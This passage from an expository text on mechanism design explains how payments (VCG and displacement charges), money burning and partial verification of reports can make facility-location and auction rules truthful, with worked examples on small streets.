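| Resident | Others' distance at the chosen sites | Others' lowest distance without her | Charge | Her distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each resident at 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The resident at 10 pays because the planner could otherwise have built at 0 and 4, and nobody would have travelled.

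Without charges, the resident at 4 gained by reporting 5.1, which brought a facility to that point. With charges, she would still travel only 1.1 if she told the same lie, but the resident at 10 would travel 4.9. Since the others could have had a total distance of zero without her, she would pay 4.9. Her travel and payment would add up to 6, compared with 4 if she told the truth.

The general proof is short. Write d(y) for a resident's true distance when the facilities are at y, and D(y) for the others' total distance according to their reports. Her distance plus her charge is

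d(y) + D(y) − (lowest possible D).

The last term doesn't depend on her report, so she wants the planner to minimize d(y) + D(y). If she reports truthfully, the planner does that.

This proof doesn't assume that locations lie along a street, so VCG works for any number of facilities on any map or network. But it requires the planner to minimize a sum of costs, which is why the midpoint rule needed its own charge.

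An honest resident also never loses by taking part. Her total is at most her distance from the nearest site the planner would have chosen without her, because the planner could have kept those sites. The resident at 10 would have been 6 from the nearest facility, and her total is 4. Monachou (2015) proves the same bound in *Money Burning Mechanism Design for Facility Location*, for a model in which everyone's location is public and residents may overstate how much service they need.

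VCG can charge residents even when the planner could get honest reports without payments. With one facility and an odd number of residents, the charges are always zero, because the median still minimizes the others' total distance after any one resident leaves. With an even number, the charges can be positive. Suppose two residents live at 0 and 10, and the planner breaks ties to the left and builds at 0. Without the resident at 0, the planner would have built at 10, so VCG charges that resident 10, the distance the other resident now has to travel.

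The same rule is also truthful without the charge. The resident at 0 then strictly prefers the truth, because the facility goes wherever she reports, up to 10. With the charge, every report from 0 to 10 costs her 10. Revenue equivalence fails here because the facility follows her report exactly, which leaves the planner some freedom over what to charge. Heydenreich and colleagues find the same failure when a supplier divides a good among retailers and one retailer always gets exactly what he asks for.

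### Residents who lie together

The median rule prevents any group of residents from lying in a way that benefits all of them, but charges do not. On Street A, suppose the residents at 0 and 2 both report −6. The midpoint moves to 2. Neither pays anything, because the other's report would have kept the facility at 2 anyway. Travel plus payment falls from 6 to 2 for the resident at 0 and from 3 to zero for the resident at 2. The resident at 10 now travels 8 and pays 8.

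The two liars don't need to compensate each other, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement. This is a serious weakness where neighbours talk, but it matters less when the planner collects reports from strangers, who would have to find each other and agree on a number. A planner who expects collusion may do better with the median, even though its maximum cost on Street A is 8 instead of 5.

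### Returning the money

Although the planner wanted honest reports, not revenue, returning the 5 in equal shares would make lying profitable again. If each resident on Street A received a third of the money, an honest resident at 10 would bear 9 minus 1.67, or 7.33. By reporting 20, she would raise the total collected to 10 and her share to 3.33, so she would bear only 5.67.

A refund gives a resident no reason to lie if it depends only on what the other residents report. With three residents, the planner can refund to each a quarter of the distance between the other two. On Street A, the refunds are 2 for the resident at 0, 2.5 for the resident at 2 and 0.5 for the resident at 10, which add up to 5, the total charged. Refunds equal charges on every street with three residents, because the charges always add up to half the distance between the outermost residents, and the three distances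 used for the refunds add up to twice that distance. After the refunds, the resident at 10 pays 3.5, while the other two receive money.

With two residents, the planner can't refund everything it collects. Each resident pays half the distance between them, so the planner collects the whole distance. If each lives at either 0 or 10, there are four possible cases. The planner has nothing to return in the two cases where they live at the same point, and 10 to return in each of the two where they live apart. But each refund depends only on the other resident's report, so the two cases where they live together involve the same four refunds as the two where they live apart. Those four refunds can't add up to both 0 and 20. Because of revenue equivalence, no other truthful charges would help.

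A similar comparison rules out a full refund for any even number of residents, while for any odd number some formula returns everything. But Green and Laffont showed in the 1970s that if people may value the outcomes in any way, no truthful payments for a rule that minimizes total cost can balance in every case. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) gives a condition that determines whether balance is possible for a given allocation rule, and compares it with Mark Walker's 1980 lemma for efficient rules.

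Where a full refund is impossible, the planner can return part of the money or give the remainder to someone who sends no report, such as a neighbouring town. *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008) mentions two studies of how to return as much VCG revenue as possible to bidders. With many residents, the midpoint rule usually collects little money, because the outermost residents tend to have close neighbours, which keeps their payments small.

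### Putting a price on distance

So far, one unit of money has been worth one unit of distance to everyone. If the planner gets this rate wrong, the displacement charge no longer prevents lying, because the resident at 10 was indifferent between honesty and lying even at the correct rate. Suppose the planner charges 1 per unit of distance, but a unit is worth 2 to her. Honesty then costs her 14 and reporting 20 costs 9, so she exaggerates. If a unit is worth 0.5 to her, honesty costs 6.5 and reporting 2 costs 4.5, so she understates.

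On Street B, the VCG charges still prevent profitable lies under larger errors in the planner's rate. If a unit of distance is worth more than 5/3 of that rate to the resident at 4, she gains by reporting just over 5. If it is worth less than 2/3 of the rate to the resident at 10, she gains by reporting 7, so that the planner builds at 0 and 4 and she walks to the one at 4. Between these limits, no resident acting alone gains by lying. A rough estimate of what a kilometre is worth may therefore be enough on some streets, but the planner cannot know which ones without knowing where people live.

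The planner could instead ask each resident what a unit of distance is worth to her, and choose the sites that minimize the total cost in money. The VCG proof still holds, but the planner's aim has changed. On Street A, if a unit is worth 3 to the resident at 10 and 1 to each of the others, the facility moves from 2 to 10, and she pays 16. She may value distance more highly because she has trouble walking, or merely because she is rich.

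Some residents may be unable to pay the displacement charge. If the resident at 10 can afford only 2, she cannot report honestly. She can report 6, which puts the facility at 3 and costs her 2, but the worst-served resident then travels 7 instead of 5. *Monotonicity, Revenue Equivalence and Budgets* (2014) extends the condition of Heydenreich and colleagues to people whose budgets are private information. A simpler remedy is to give every resident the same sum in advance. This leaves incentives unchanged because the sum does not depend on anyone's report, but the planner has to fund it.

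### When the planner cannot find the best sites

The VCG proof requires the planner to find the sites with the lowest social cost. This is easy on a street, because each facility serves a group of consecutive residents and a computer can quickly compare the possible divisions. Procaccia and Tennenholtz single out problems of this kind, where a planner can compute the optimum and use payments to make truthful reporting compatible with it, but no truthful rule without payments achieves it.

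On a general network, finding the best sites can take far longer. With 100 possible sites, the planner has 4,950 ways to place two facilities but about 17 trillion ways to place ten. Nguyen notes in *On Randomized Strategy-Proof Mechanisms without Payment for Facility Location Games* that VCG may need an exponential-time algorithm. Cheng and Zhou (2015) list VCG's need for an exact optimum as a disadvantage in *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games*.

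VCG charges do not guarantee truthful reports when the planner's choice is only nearly optimal. The charges make each resident want the lowest social cost, so she may lie to correct the planner's mistake. Suppose the planner on Street A builds at the mean instead of the median. The facility goes to 4, where the social cost is 12, but the best site is 2, where it is 10. If the resident at 10 reports 4, the mean falls to 2. She travels 2 more, but she pays 4 less for the extra distance she causes others to travel, so she is 2 better off.

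One such lie improves the outcome, but several may not. The resident at 2 could also correct the mistake alone by reporting −4. If both lie, the facility goes to 0 and the social cost is 12 again.

The planner can avoid this by drawing up a list of plans before seeing any reports and always choosing the best plan on the list. The VCG proof then works as before, with "lowest possible" meaning the lowest on the list. The sites may be worse than the optimum, but no resident can gain by lying. Procaccia and Tennenholtz describe another approach, common in computer science, of designing an approximation and its payments together.

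### Charges in time or worse service

A planner who may not take money can sometimes impose a different kind of loss. Hartline and Roughgarden note that a computer network can delay a user's traffic. They call such losses *money burning*, because the user loses something and nobody receives it. In Monachou's health care example, patients pay nothing for treatment, but waiting times limit demand for popular hospitals. Neither the patients nor whoever funds the treatment gains from the wait.

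A planner who imposes extra walking instead of a fee doesn't have to convert distance into money, and can impose it even on residents who have no money. Hartline and Roughgarden's model doesn't remove the conversion problem in general, because it assumes that everyone knows how much value each person loses from a given delay.

The main disadvantage is that a burnt charge is a real loss, so the planner has to count it as part of the cost. On Street A, the resident at 10 bears a total of 9 in travel and charges under the midpoint rule with burnt charges. Under the median rule, which has no charges, nobody bears more than 8. In the worst case, all the residents but one live at 0 and the last lives at 10. She then bears 10, while at the best site nobody would travel more than 5, so the approximation ratio is 2, the same as the median's. The planner can burn less by building 5 units off the street,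 as in the rule of Gomes and colleagues. Nobody on Street A is then more than about 7.1 from the facility.

Burnt VCG charges can be expensive too. On Street B, they add 4 to a social cost of 4. If one of the two residents at 0 moves away, the best sites still have a social cost of 4, but each of the three remaining residents now bears 4 in travel and charges, for a total of 12. In Monachou's version of VCG, the planner makes residents use the farthest facility for part of their demand, and chooses that part so that the extra travel equals the VCG charge. She proves that this is truthful when the residents live along a line, and that the total is at most n times the optimum. The total reaches that bound when there is one fewer facility than residents.

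Money burning does better in auctions of several identical items, where the planner wants to give the items to the people who value them most. Hartline and Roughgarden show that without charges, the value achieved can shrink by a factor proportional to the number of bidders, while with burnt charges the factor is proportional only to the logarithm of that number.

Burning payments is not always worthwhile. Suppose two people value a single place at 10 and 6. A standard auction gives it to the first person and charges her 6, and burning that payment leaves a value of 4. Assigning the place by coin flip, with no payment, leaves an average of 8. The coin flip is better whenever the higher value is less than three times the lower one.

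On a street, a planner has less reason to burn money, because the median and the lotteries already make good use of the reports without payments. Even a planner who never collects the charges may still use them to identify which lies to block.

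## Choosing which lies to block

A planner who is not allowed to charge residents can still make the midpoint rule truthful by blocking some of their lies. Which lies the planner blocks matters more than how many. On Street A, with residents at 0, 2 and 10, a check that catches every lie longer than half a unit still leaves the rule open to manipulation. Another check lets the resident at 10 report any location on 18 units of the street, but gives her no reason to lie.

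### The reports a resident can send

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, introduced the standard model, in which the messages a person can send depend on what is true of her. On a street, M(x) is the set of places that a resident at x can report. This set always includes x, and without verification it is the whole street. A rule is truthful under M if no report in M(x) brings the facility closer to a resident at x than the truth does, whatever the others report.

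Limiting reports in this way can undermine the revelation principle. When the planner carries out the residents' strategies for them, a resident who lies about her location is treated like someone who lives at the location she reports. She could have copied that person's strategy herself if there were no verification, but verification may have prevented her from doing so.

In the earlier example, nobody could overstate her location by more than 1, so a resident at 6 could not report 8, as a resident at 7 would. But if the planner treats a report of 7 as 8, the resident at 6 can get the same site by reporting 7.

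Green and Laffont identified the checks under which the principle still holds. Their *nested range condition* requires that if someone at x can report y, and someone at y can report z, then someone at x can also report z. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) gives a short proof that this condition is sufficient. A resident at x who poses as someone at y gets only what that person could have obtained, and under the condition the resident could have obtained it directly.

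One-sided checks usually meet the condition. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) describes people who can hide favourable evidence but cannot fabricate it, and hiding some evidence and then some more has the same result as hiding it all at once. Every asymmetric verification also meets the condition. If x can pose as y and y can pose as z, then z cannot pose as x because that would complete a cycle, so x must be able to pose as z. A limit on how far people can misstate their locations does not meet the condition. If the limit is 3, someone at 10 can report 13 and someone at 13 can report 16, but someone at 10 cannot report 16.

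Where the condition fails, a planner may do better by announcing one rule and expecting residents to lie in ways that produce the results of another. Singh and Wittman (2001) thought the condition might be too restrictive and studied such rules in general. Finding the best one is NP-hard, however, and *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that it remains so even when everybody values the outcomes in the same way. Most researchers therefore look for checks that ensure residents do best by telling the truth.

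### Why limiting the size of lies does not help

The most obvious check catches big lies. A planner may know roughly where each resident lives, so a report far from the truth would stand out. This kind of verification is *symmetric*, because if x is close enough to y for a resident at x to report y undetected, then a resident at y can also report x undetected.

Suppose the planner on Street A catches every lie longer than half a unit. The resident at 10 can still report 10.5, which moves the facility from 5 to 5.25, 0.25 closer to her. A tighter limit would reduce her gain but not eliminate it.

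Changing the rule doesn't help either. Fotakis and Zampetakis study rules that place one facility on a street without using a lottery. They prove that, however small ε is, if such a rule gives nobody a reason to lie by ε or less, it gives nobody a reason to lie at all. The check therefore can't make an untruthful rule of this kind truthful.

The proof uses a path of short lies. Suppose that no resident can gain from a lie of length ε or less, but that a resident at x would gain by reporting some distant place z.

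1. Walk from x to z in steps no longer than ε, and stop at the first place, y, that she would gain by reporting. Let w be the place one step before y.
2. Let b be the site that follows from reporting w, and c the site that follows from reporting y. The resident at x gains from reporting y but not from reporting w, so she prefers c to b.
3. A resident at y likes c at least as much as b, because otherwise she would gain from the short lie of reporting w.
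4. Everyone who prefers c to b lives on the same side of the point halfway between them. Since w lies between x and y, a resident at w also prefers c to b.
5. She can get c by reporting y, which is a lie of length ε or less. So a short lie pays after all, which contradicts the assumption.

Suppose a town has vacant lots at 0 and 10, and the planner builds the facility at 0 if a particular resident reports a location left of 4, and at 10 otherwise. If she lives at 4.5, she would prefer the facility at 0, but a check that catches reports more than 0.1 from her true location stops her from reporting 3.9. If she lives at 4.05, she also prefers 0, and she can report 3.99 undetected.

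The argument works if, whenever the residents at both ends of the path prefer one outcome to another, everyone in between does too. This is true of rankings in an election, where the shortest lie swaps two neighbouring candidates, because a voter can turn any ranking into any other by such swaps without swapping the same pair twice. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still holds when voters can lie only by making one such swap.

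The path of allowed lies must also be unbroken. If the planner can verify which of two districts a resident lives in, no such path crosses the boundary, so the planner can use a different rule in each district. Each rule must still be truthful within its district without any checks.

A limit on the size of lies restricts how far they can move the facility, although it doesn't make any more rules truthful. If nobody can misstate her location by more than 3, each end of the reported street is within 3 of the true end, so the midpoint rule puts the facility within 3 of the true midpoint. On Street A, the exaggerations can cancel out. If the resident at 0 reports −3 and the resident at 10 reports 13, the facility goes to the true midpoint, 5, and none of the three residents could do better by changing her report.

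### Exceptions with two facilities or a lottery

Fotakis and Zampetakis found that, with two facilities, limiting the size of lies can make some untruthful rules truthful. Suppose the neighbours' reports are fixed, and the planner builds at 0 and 10 if a resident reports 7.5 or more, and otherwise puts both facilities at 5. If she lives at 0 and reports honestly, the nearest facility is 5 away, but if she reports 8, the planner builds one at 0.

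Now suppose no lie can be longer than 3. Only people to the left of 2.5 would prefer the other pair of sites, and they would need a lie longer than 5 to get it. Anyone between 2.5 and 7.5 is at least as close to 5 as to 0 or 10, so she has nothing to gain. Anyone further right already gets the pair she prefers. The rule is therefore truthful with the check but not without it.

The path argument fails because residents at 0 and 10 both prefer facilities at 0 and 10, but a resident at 5 prefers a facility at 5. This cannot happen with one facility.

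Few planners would want this rule, and the same check does not make the rule that minimizes the social cost truthful. Street B has residents at 0, 0, 4 and 10. If the resident at 4 lived at 4.95 instead, she would walk 4.95 to the facility at 0. By reporting 5.05, she would make the planner pair her with the resident at 10 and build a facility 0.1 from her home. A planner who wants to minimize the social cost with two facilities therefore needs other kinds of check.

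The path argument can also fail for lotteries, even with one facility. Suppose the planner tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 10 if a resident reports 8 or more. For any other report, the planner builds at 5 with probability 1/2 and at −2 or 12 with probability 1/4 each. A resident at 0 prefers the coin toss, which puts the facility an average of 5 away from her instead of 6. A resident at 5 prefers the other lottery, which puts it an average of 3.5 away instead of 5. Only people to the left of 2 want the coin toss and don't get it, and they would have to lie by more than 6 to get it, so the rule is truthful in expectation if the planner catches all lies longer than 3. Fotakis and Zampetakis extend their result to lotteries, but only under a stronger condition, which distances on a street do not satisfy.

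### A check that works for the midpoint

Fotakis and Zampetakis's check for the midpoint rule depends on the direction of a lie as well as its size. A resident may not claim to be farther from m, the midpoint of the others' outermost reports, than she really is. The table shows the effect of this check on Street A when the neighbours are honest.

| Resident | m | Reports allowed | Sites she can bring about | Site if she is honest |
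|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 to 12 | 5 to 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 to 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | −8 to 10 | −3 to 5 | 5 |

In each row, the honest site is the closest one to her home that she can get.

This holds on every street. If a resident lives between her neighbours' outermost reports, every place she is allowed to report is also between them, so the facility stays at m whatever she does. If she lives beyond them, say to the right, an honest report moves the facility from m part of the way toward her. Every other report she can send is further left, so it moves the facility toward her by less, leaves it at m, or moves it away from her.

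The check also satisfies the nested range condition, because a chain of claims that each move closer to m cannot end farther from it. With this check, the planner therefore loses nothing by requiring honest reports.

Groups cannot get around the check either. The residents at 0 and 2 could beat the displacement charge by both reporting −6. Under the check, once the resident at 2 reports −6, m is 2 for the resident at 0, so she can report only places from 0 to 4.

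The same is true of any group that wants to move the facility left. Its members must all live to the left of the honest site, and one of them must report a place further left than anybody's home. That report is at least as far from her m as the rightmost report is. The check allows it only if she lives at least that far from m on the other side. She would then live at the right-hand end of the street, and the move would leave her worse off. Moves to the right fail for the same reason.

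The check blocks more lies than it needs to. With neighbours at 0 and 2, the resident at 10 gains only from reports between 10 and 30. A report of 30 puts the facility at 15, which is as far from her as 5, where an honest report would put it. Reports above 30 or below −8 hurt her, so a planner who knew the neighbours' reports in advance would not need to block those lies.

Ceppi and colleagues suggest that the planner can also start from a report and ask who would have gained by sending it. When the third resident on Street A reports 10, the facility goes to 5. If she really lived at 3, an honest report would have put it at 1.5, which is closer to her than 5 is, so she would have had no reason to report 10. She would have gained only if she lived between 3⅓ and 10, so the planner needs to rule out only those locations to trust the report. Evidence such as travel receipts might be enough,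 if residents can throw receipts away but cannot forge them.

### Reading the check off the charges

The planner could also have found this check from the charges, without noticing anything special about midpoints, by blocking every lie that would carry a higher charge than the truth. This rule comes from Proposition 1 of Fotakis and Zampetakis.

For the midpoint rule, the displacement charge is the distance from m to the chosen site. If the neighbours are at 0 and 2, m is 1 and the charges are as follows.

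| Report of the third resident | Site | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −9 | 10 |
| −8 | −3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 9 |

The charge is zero for reports between 0 and 2 and rises by half a unit for each unit outside that range. A resident at 10 would pay 4 if she told the truth. The reports that would cost her 4 or less are exactly those from −8 to 10, the same interval as before.

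The two methods differ slightly for a resident who lives between her neighbours. The resident at 2 has neighbours at 0 and 10, and she would pay nothing for any report in that range, so the check derived from the charges allows them all. The midpoint check allows only reports from 2 to 8. Both checks work because the facility stays at 5 for all of these reports.

The method also works for the mean rule. An honest report again pulls the facility part of the way toward the resident from the site the planner would have chosen without her, so the displacement charge is truthful for the same reason. On Street A, the resident at 10 moves the mean from 1 to 4 and would pay 3. Her charge for any report is a third of the report's distance from 1, the mean of the other reports. The resulting check stops anyone from claiming to be farther from the mean of the others' reports than she is.

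Fotakis and Zampetakis extend the same idea to elections. If the candidate with the most first-place votes wins, voters have no reason to lie as long as they cannot overstate how much they like the winner.

For rules that payments cannot make truthful, such as the crossing rule, the planner has to work from the deviation graph instead.

### One check for many rules

The midpoint check depends on the neighbours' reports, but some planners must decide what to verify before anyone has reported, or even before choosing a placement rule.

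Ceppi and colleagues call a resident's report *harmless* if it never gets her a better outcome than the truth under any of the rules the planner might use. Each list of neighbours' reports counts as a separate rule, because it gives her a different set of possible sites. The harmless reports form her *harmless set*, and the planner has to block every report outside it. Ceppi and colleagues work out this set for all the rules that payments can make truthful.

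They begin with two possible outcomes. Suppose a library can go on either of two lots, and a resident values it at 5 on the first and 8 on the second. Any rule that payments can make truthful puts the library on the second lot if she reports valuing it at least c more there, where c may depend on her neighbours' reports. Her true difference is 3, so if c is below 3, she gets the second lot by reporting honestly. If c is above 3, she gets it only by claiming a difference of at least c.

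She can therefore gain only by overstating the difference. Reporting 5 and 7 is harmless, and so is reporting 20 and 22, although both of those values are far too high. Reporting 0 and 8 is not harmless, even though she has overstated neither value.

If we plot her value for the first lot on one axis and her value for the second on the other, the reports with a difference of 3 form a sloping line through the truth. The harmless reports fill the half of the plane on the side of this line that contains the reports with equal values. The truth lies on the edge of that half, so there are harmful lies as close to it as we like. Ceppi and colleagues point out that this is why limiting the size of lies does so little.

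With more outcomes, the planner applies this test to every pair of them, and a report is harmless only if it passes every time. On a street, this can leave few harmless lies or none. Suppose there are vacant lots at 0 and 10. A resident at 7 prefers 10 to 0 because it is 4 units closer. Claiming to live further right makes this preference look stronger, so the planner must block lies to the right and can ignore lies to the left. If there is also a lot at 20, she prefers 0 to 20, and claiming to live further left makes that preference look stronger. Under some rule, lies to the left now benefit her too, so none of her lies are harmless.

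Harmless sets are larger when people can value each outcome independently. Suppose a bidder wants only one of two paintings, which she values at 5 and 8, and may get neither. She must not overstate either value, which follows from comparing each painting with nothing. She also must not overstate how much more she values the second painting than the first, which follows from comparing the two. Apart from ties, every report that meets these three conditions is harmless, such as 4 and 5, or 3 and 2. Ceppi and colleagues prove that a VCG auction has the same harmless set as the whole class of deterministic rules, because rival bids can produce any pair of prices. If the seller sets minimum prices, fewer pairs are possible and the harmless set can grow.

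The set is also the same for lotteries that stay truthful once the draw is known, since each is a random choice among deterministic truthful rules. It is much smaller for lotteries that are truthful only in expectation. Suppose a rule offers the same bidder either the first painting for certain or a 50% chance of the second. She values the paintings at 5 and 4, so she prefers the certain painting by 1. If she reports 4 and 5, she appears to prefer it by 1.5 (4 against 2.5). She would therefore gain from this lie under a rule that gives the certain painting only to people who prefer it by at least 1.2, although the lie was harmless under every deterministic rule.

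Multiplying both values by the same factor, as in a report of 2.5 and 4, avoids the problem because it shrinks every such difference in proportion. Ceppi and colleagues prove that when there are at least three outcomes and she values all of them differently, these scaled-down versions of the truth are the only harmless reports, with one exception. If no outcome has a known value of zero, she can also add the same amount to every value, which doesn't change how she compares the outcomes.

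A planner who relies on verification may therefore have to check much more if the rule uses chance, whereas lotteries were often the best option without money or checks. But this result covers every lottery that payments could make truthful, and a planner who has already chosen one lottery may need far fewer checks. For example, Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery for the maximum cost on a street needs no checks.

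### Bidders who want one bundle or several

Auctions are a good setting for testing whether a simple one-sided check can replace money. In *Combinatorial Auctions without Money*, Fotakis, Krysta and Ventre (2013) consider a government that allocates business licences for cities. Each company wants licences for some bundle of cities so that it can sell the stock it holds there. The price of the product is public, so a company's profit depends only on its stock. A company can hide stock from an inspector, but it cannot show stock that it does not have. The government inspects only the cities where a company has won a licence, so a company can say anything about bundles it does not win.

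If each company wants only one bundle, this check can replace payments. A company then either wins its bundle or doesn't, and only reports that exaggerate the bundle's value can do harm. Fotakis and colleagues show that any allocation rule that payments make truthful for such bidders is also truthful without payments if nobody can overbid on the bundle she wins. The rule does not change, so any approximation guarantee still holds.

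This is no longer true when a bidder would accept any of several bundles. Suppose Ana values a licence for the first city at 5 and one for the second at 8, and wants only one of them. Ben wants only the second city, which he values at 6. The best allocation gives Ana the first city and Ben the second, for a total of 11, but Ana would rather have the second. If she bids 0 for the first city and 8 for the second, the best allocation appears to give her the second city and Ben nothing, for a total of 8.

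An inspector who visits the second city finds exactly the stock Ana declared. She got what she wanted by underbidding on a city she did not win. VCG charges would have stopped her, since the second city would have cost her 6, leaving her a net value of 2, compared with 5 if she had been honest. The check fails because it does not account for the size of the difference she claims between the two cities.

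Fotakis and colleagues prove that, for bidders of this kind, no truthful deterministic auction with this check has an approximation ratio below 2 without money. For randomized auctions, the lower bound is 5/4 if the auction must stay truthful once the draw is known, and 1.09 if it need only be truthful in expectation. A truthful auction with payments can achieve the best total in every case, provided the seller has enough computing power to find it.

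The same check can also make an auction truthful when no payments could. The seller takes the bids from highest to lowest and accepts each one that does not conflict with an earlier choice. In the example, Ana's bid of 8 comes first, so she gets the second city and Ben gets nothing. The total is 8 instead of 11, but Ana has her favourite licence, and Ben could win only by bidding more than 8 for a city that he values at 6, which the inspector would catch. On any set of bids, the ratio of this *greedy* auction is at most one more than the number of goods in the largest bundle that anyone wants.

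Fotakis and colleagues show that no payments can make the greedy auction truthful. In a later paper, *The Power of Verification for Greedy Mechanism Design*, Fotakis, Krysta and Ventre (2018) prove that greedy auctions of this type are truthful without money if and only if people are prevented from overbidding on what they win. A planner who wants a simple check like this may therefore have to choose a placement rule that suits it, and accept a worse outcome than the optimum.

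## Verification for several facilities

With two or more facilities, residents can still manipulate the rule that minimizes the social cost, even if the planner catches long lies. Ferraioli and colleagues found three conditions that together prevent this manipulation for any number of facilities on a street, without payments or a lottery. All three concern the facility a resident is assigned to, so the planner can apply them only after choosing the sites.

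### The three conditions

Suppose a resident lives at t and reports b. Let y be the facility nearest to b once the planner has chosen the sites.

- **Assignment:** she must use the facility at y, even if another one is closer to her home. The literature calls this *cluster imposing*.
- **Distance:** she cannot claim to be closer to y than she is, so |b − y| must be at least |t − y|. This is *no underbidding*.
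- **Side:** she cannot claim to live on the other side of y. Unless t or b is exactly at y, both must be to its left or both to its right. This is *direction imposing*.

She may still claim to live farther from the facility than she does.

On Street B, with residents at 0, 0, 4 and 10, the resident at 4 gained by reporting 5.1, which brought a facility to that point. Her report implies that she lives at distance 0 from the facility, but she lives 1.1 away, so the distance check catches her. The check also catches the other reports that would help her on this street, because each brings a facility to the exact place she reports.

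### How a planner could enforce them

Catchment areas enforce the assignment, as they do for public schools in many countries. *In Defense of Bureaucracy in the Metric Facility Location Problem* (Gravin and Scheder, 2012) gives an example from Scheder's life. He lived in Zürich, said so when he applied for a Chinese visa, and cycled ten minutes to the consulate there. A friend who also lived in Zürich had registered in central Switzerland for fiscal reasons, and had to take a two-hour train ride to the embassy in Bern. A library that lends only to cardholders could also enforce catchment areas, but bus stops have no such check.

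The planner has to measure how far each resident travels for the distance check. Ferraioli and colleagues argue that people can make a trip longer than necessary but not shorter. This is true of the whole journey, but a resident can shorten the part that leaves a record. Someone who lives three kilometres away and claims to live one kilometre away could walk two kilometres and buy a bus ticket for the last one. People also travel to a library from work on some days and from home on others, so the planner would have to decide which trip counts.

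The side check needs something like separate left and right entrances. Ferraioli and colleagues give the example of routers, which can identify the part of a network a message came from if nobody can fake the area code in its source address. On a real street, a resident can walk past the building and use the other door. Ferraioli and colleagues call the side check arguably the most controversial of the three conditions and less practical than the other two.

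If the evidence comes from residents' trips, the planner gets it only after the facilities are open. The planner can then use it to penalize residents who lied, but not to change where the facilities are. The scheme therefore works only if the penalty is large enough to deter lying.

### Why the three conditions are enough

Ferraioli and colleagues prove the theorem by contradiction, supposing that a profitable lie passes all the checks. They distinguish four cases by where the facilities are relative to the resident's home. In the case that matches Street B, the facility she gets by reporting honestly is on her left, and the one she wants to get by lying is on her right.

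Let X be the plan the planner chooses if the agent is honest, and let x be the location of her nearest facility in that plan. Let Y be the plan the planner chooses if she lies, and let y be the location of the facility assigned to her. On Street B, she lives at 4, x is 0 and y is 5.1.

1. The side check means that b is not to the right of y, and the distance check means that b is at least as far from y as t is. So b must be to the left of t, by some distance δ.
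2. When her report moves from t to b, her distance from y grows by exactly δ. Her distance from x grows by less than δ, and may shrink, because she has moved toward x.
3. At her true location, X costs no more than Y, since the planner chose it. At her reported location, X therefore costs strictly less than Y.
4. The planner would then have chosen X after the lie as well, which contradicts the assumption that the lie led to Y.

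To get the planner to build at y, she has to make a facility there look more useful to her than it is. She can do this only by claiming to live nearer to y or beyond it, and the checks rule out both claims.

If x and y are both on her left, the checks allow her only to exaggerate to the right. This adds δ to her reported distance from each of them, so it gives Y no advantage over X. The lie can matter only if the two plans tie and the planner breaks the tie differently when she lies than when she tells the truth. The theorem therefore assumes consistent tie-breaking, meaning that if two plans tie for best on both lists of reports, the planner chooses the same one both times.

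For example, suppose a street has one facility and residents at 0 and 10. Every site between them has the same social cost. The planner builds at 0 when both residents report truthfully, but would build at 10 if the resident there reported 12. She could then get the facility built at her own location with a lie that passes all three checks.

Ceppi and colleagues explain the conditions with the example of a resident who lives between two possible sites and prefers the one on the right. She can gain only by reporting a location to the right of her own. The distance check blocks false reports that stop short of the site, and the side check blocks those that go past it. The researchers also extend the theorem from the optimal rule to every rule that payments can make truthful, provided that all residents who are indifferent between two outcomes, given the rule's charges, get the same one.

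The midpoint rule does not meet this last requirement. On Street A, with neighbours at 0 and 2 and with the charges in place, residents at 10 and 20 are each indifferent between sites 5 and 10, but the rule gives them different sites. Without the charges, the resident at 10 can report 20 and get a facility at her own location. Her report overstates her distance from that facility as 10 instead of 0, which the three conditions allow.

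### What goes wrong without each one

In an example from Ferraioli and colleagues, the planner checks distances and sides but lets residents use any facility. One resident is at 0, six are at 1, five at 2, one at 3, three at 15 and two at 30. The best two sites are 1 and 15, which give a social cost of 38. The resident at 3 then walks a distance of 2.

If she reports 31, three people appear to live around 30, so the planner builds at 2 and 30 instead. She walks 1 to the facility at 2, while the true social cost rises to 48. She passes both checks because she lives 1 to the right of her nearest facility, as she claimed, although it is a different facility. Under the assignment condition, she would have to use the facility at 30, which is 27 away.

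Street B shows why the planner needs the distance check. The agent's report of 5.1 passes the side check because it is exactly at the facility, and the planner assigns her to the facility she wants to use anyway.

Ferraioli and colleagues illustrate the need for the side check with a resident at 2 who reports 4. On the street in their preprint, this lie does not help her, because the planner would build at 4, not at 3 as they state. The idea works on a slightly different street, with two residents at −4, five at 0, one at 2 and two at 3. The best sites are −4 and 0, with a social cost of 8, and the resident at 2 walks 2. If she reports 4, the planner builds at 0 and 3, and she walks 1. She has reported her distance from the facility at 3 correctly, but placed herself on the wrong side of it.

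The planner therefore cannot drop any of the three conditions. A different set of checks might block the same lies at a lower cost, and Ferraioli and colleagues leave open how best to express the checks in each application.

### Different conditions for the maximum cost

A planner who wants to minimize the maximum distance from any resident to the nearest of two facilities divides the residents into two groups and builds at the midpoint of each. A resident at the end of a group can bring the facility closer by exaggerating her position. With residents at 0, 1, 10 and 11, the facilities are at 0.5 and 10.5. If the resident at 11 reports 11.4, the right-hand facility moves to 10.7, and she walks 0.3 instead of 0.5.

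The planner therefore has to stop people from overstating their distance as well as understating it. Ferraioli and colleagues call this *no cost forging* and suggest it for settings where people must document their expenses. Their theorem for the maximum cost uses it with the assignment condition and does not need the side check.

It still matters which facility each resident is assigned to. With residents at 0, 1 and 2, the planner builds at 0 and 1.5, breaking a tie to the left, and the resident at 1 walks 0.5. If she reports 5 instead, the planner builds at 1 and 5. Her reported and true locations are then both at distance zero from a facility, but the first is at the facility at 5 and the second is at the facility at 1.

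If the planner knows a resident's exact distance from her assigned facility, she can lie only by reporting the point at the same distance on its other side. This usually changes nothing. The facility is midway between the two ends of its group, so her home and the reported point are either both between the ends or both at them. If they are between the ends, other residents determine where the group begins and ends.

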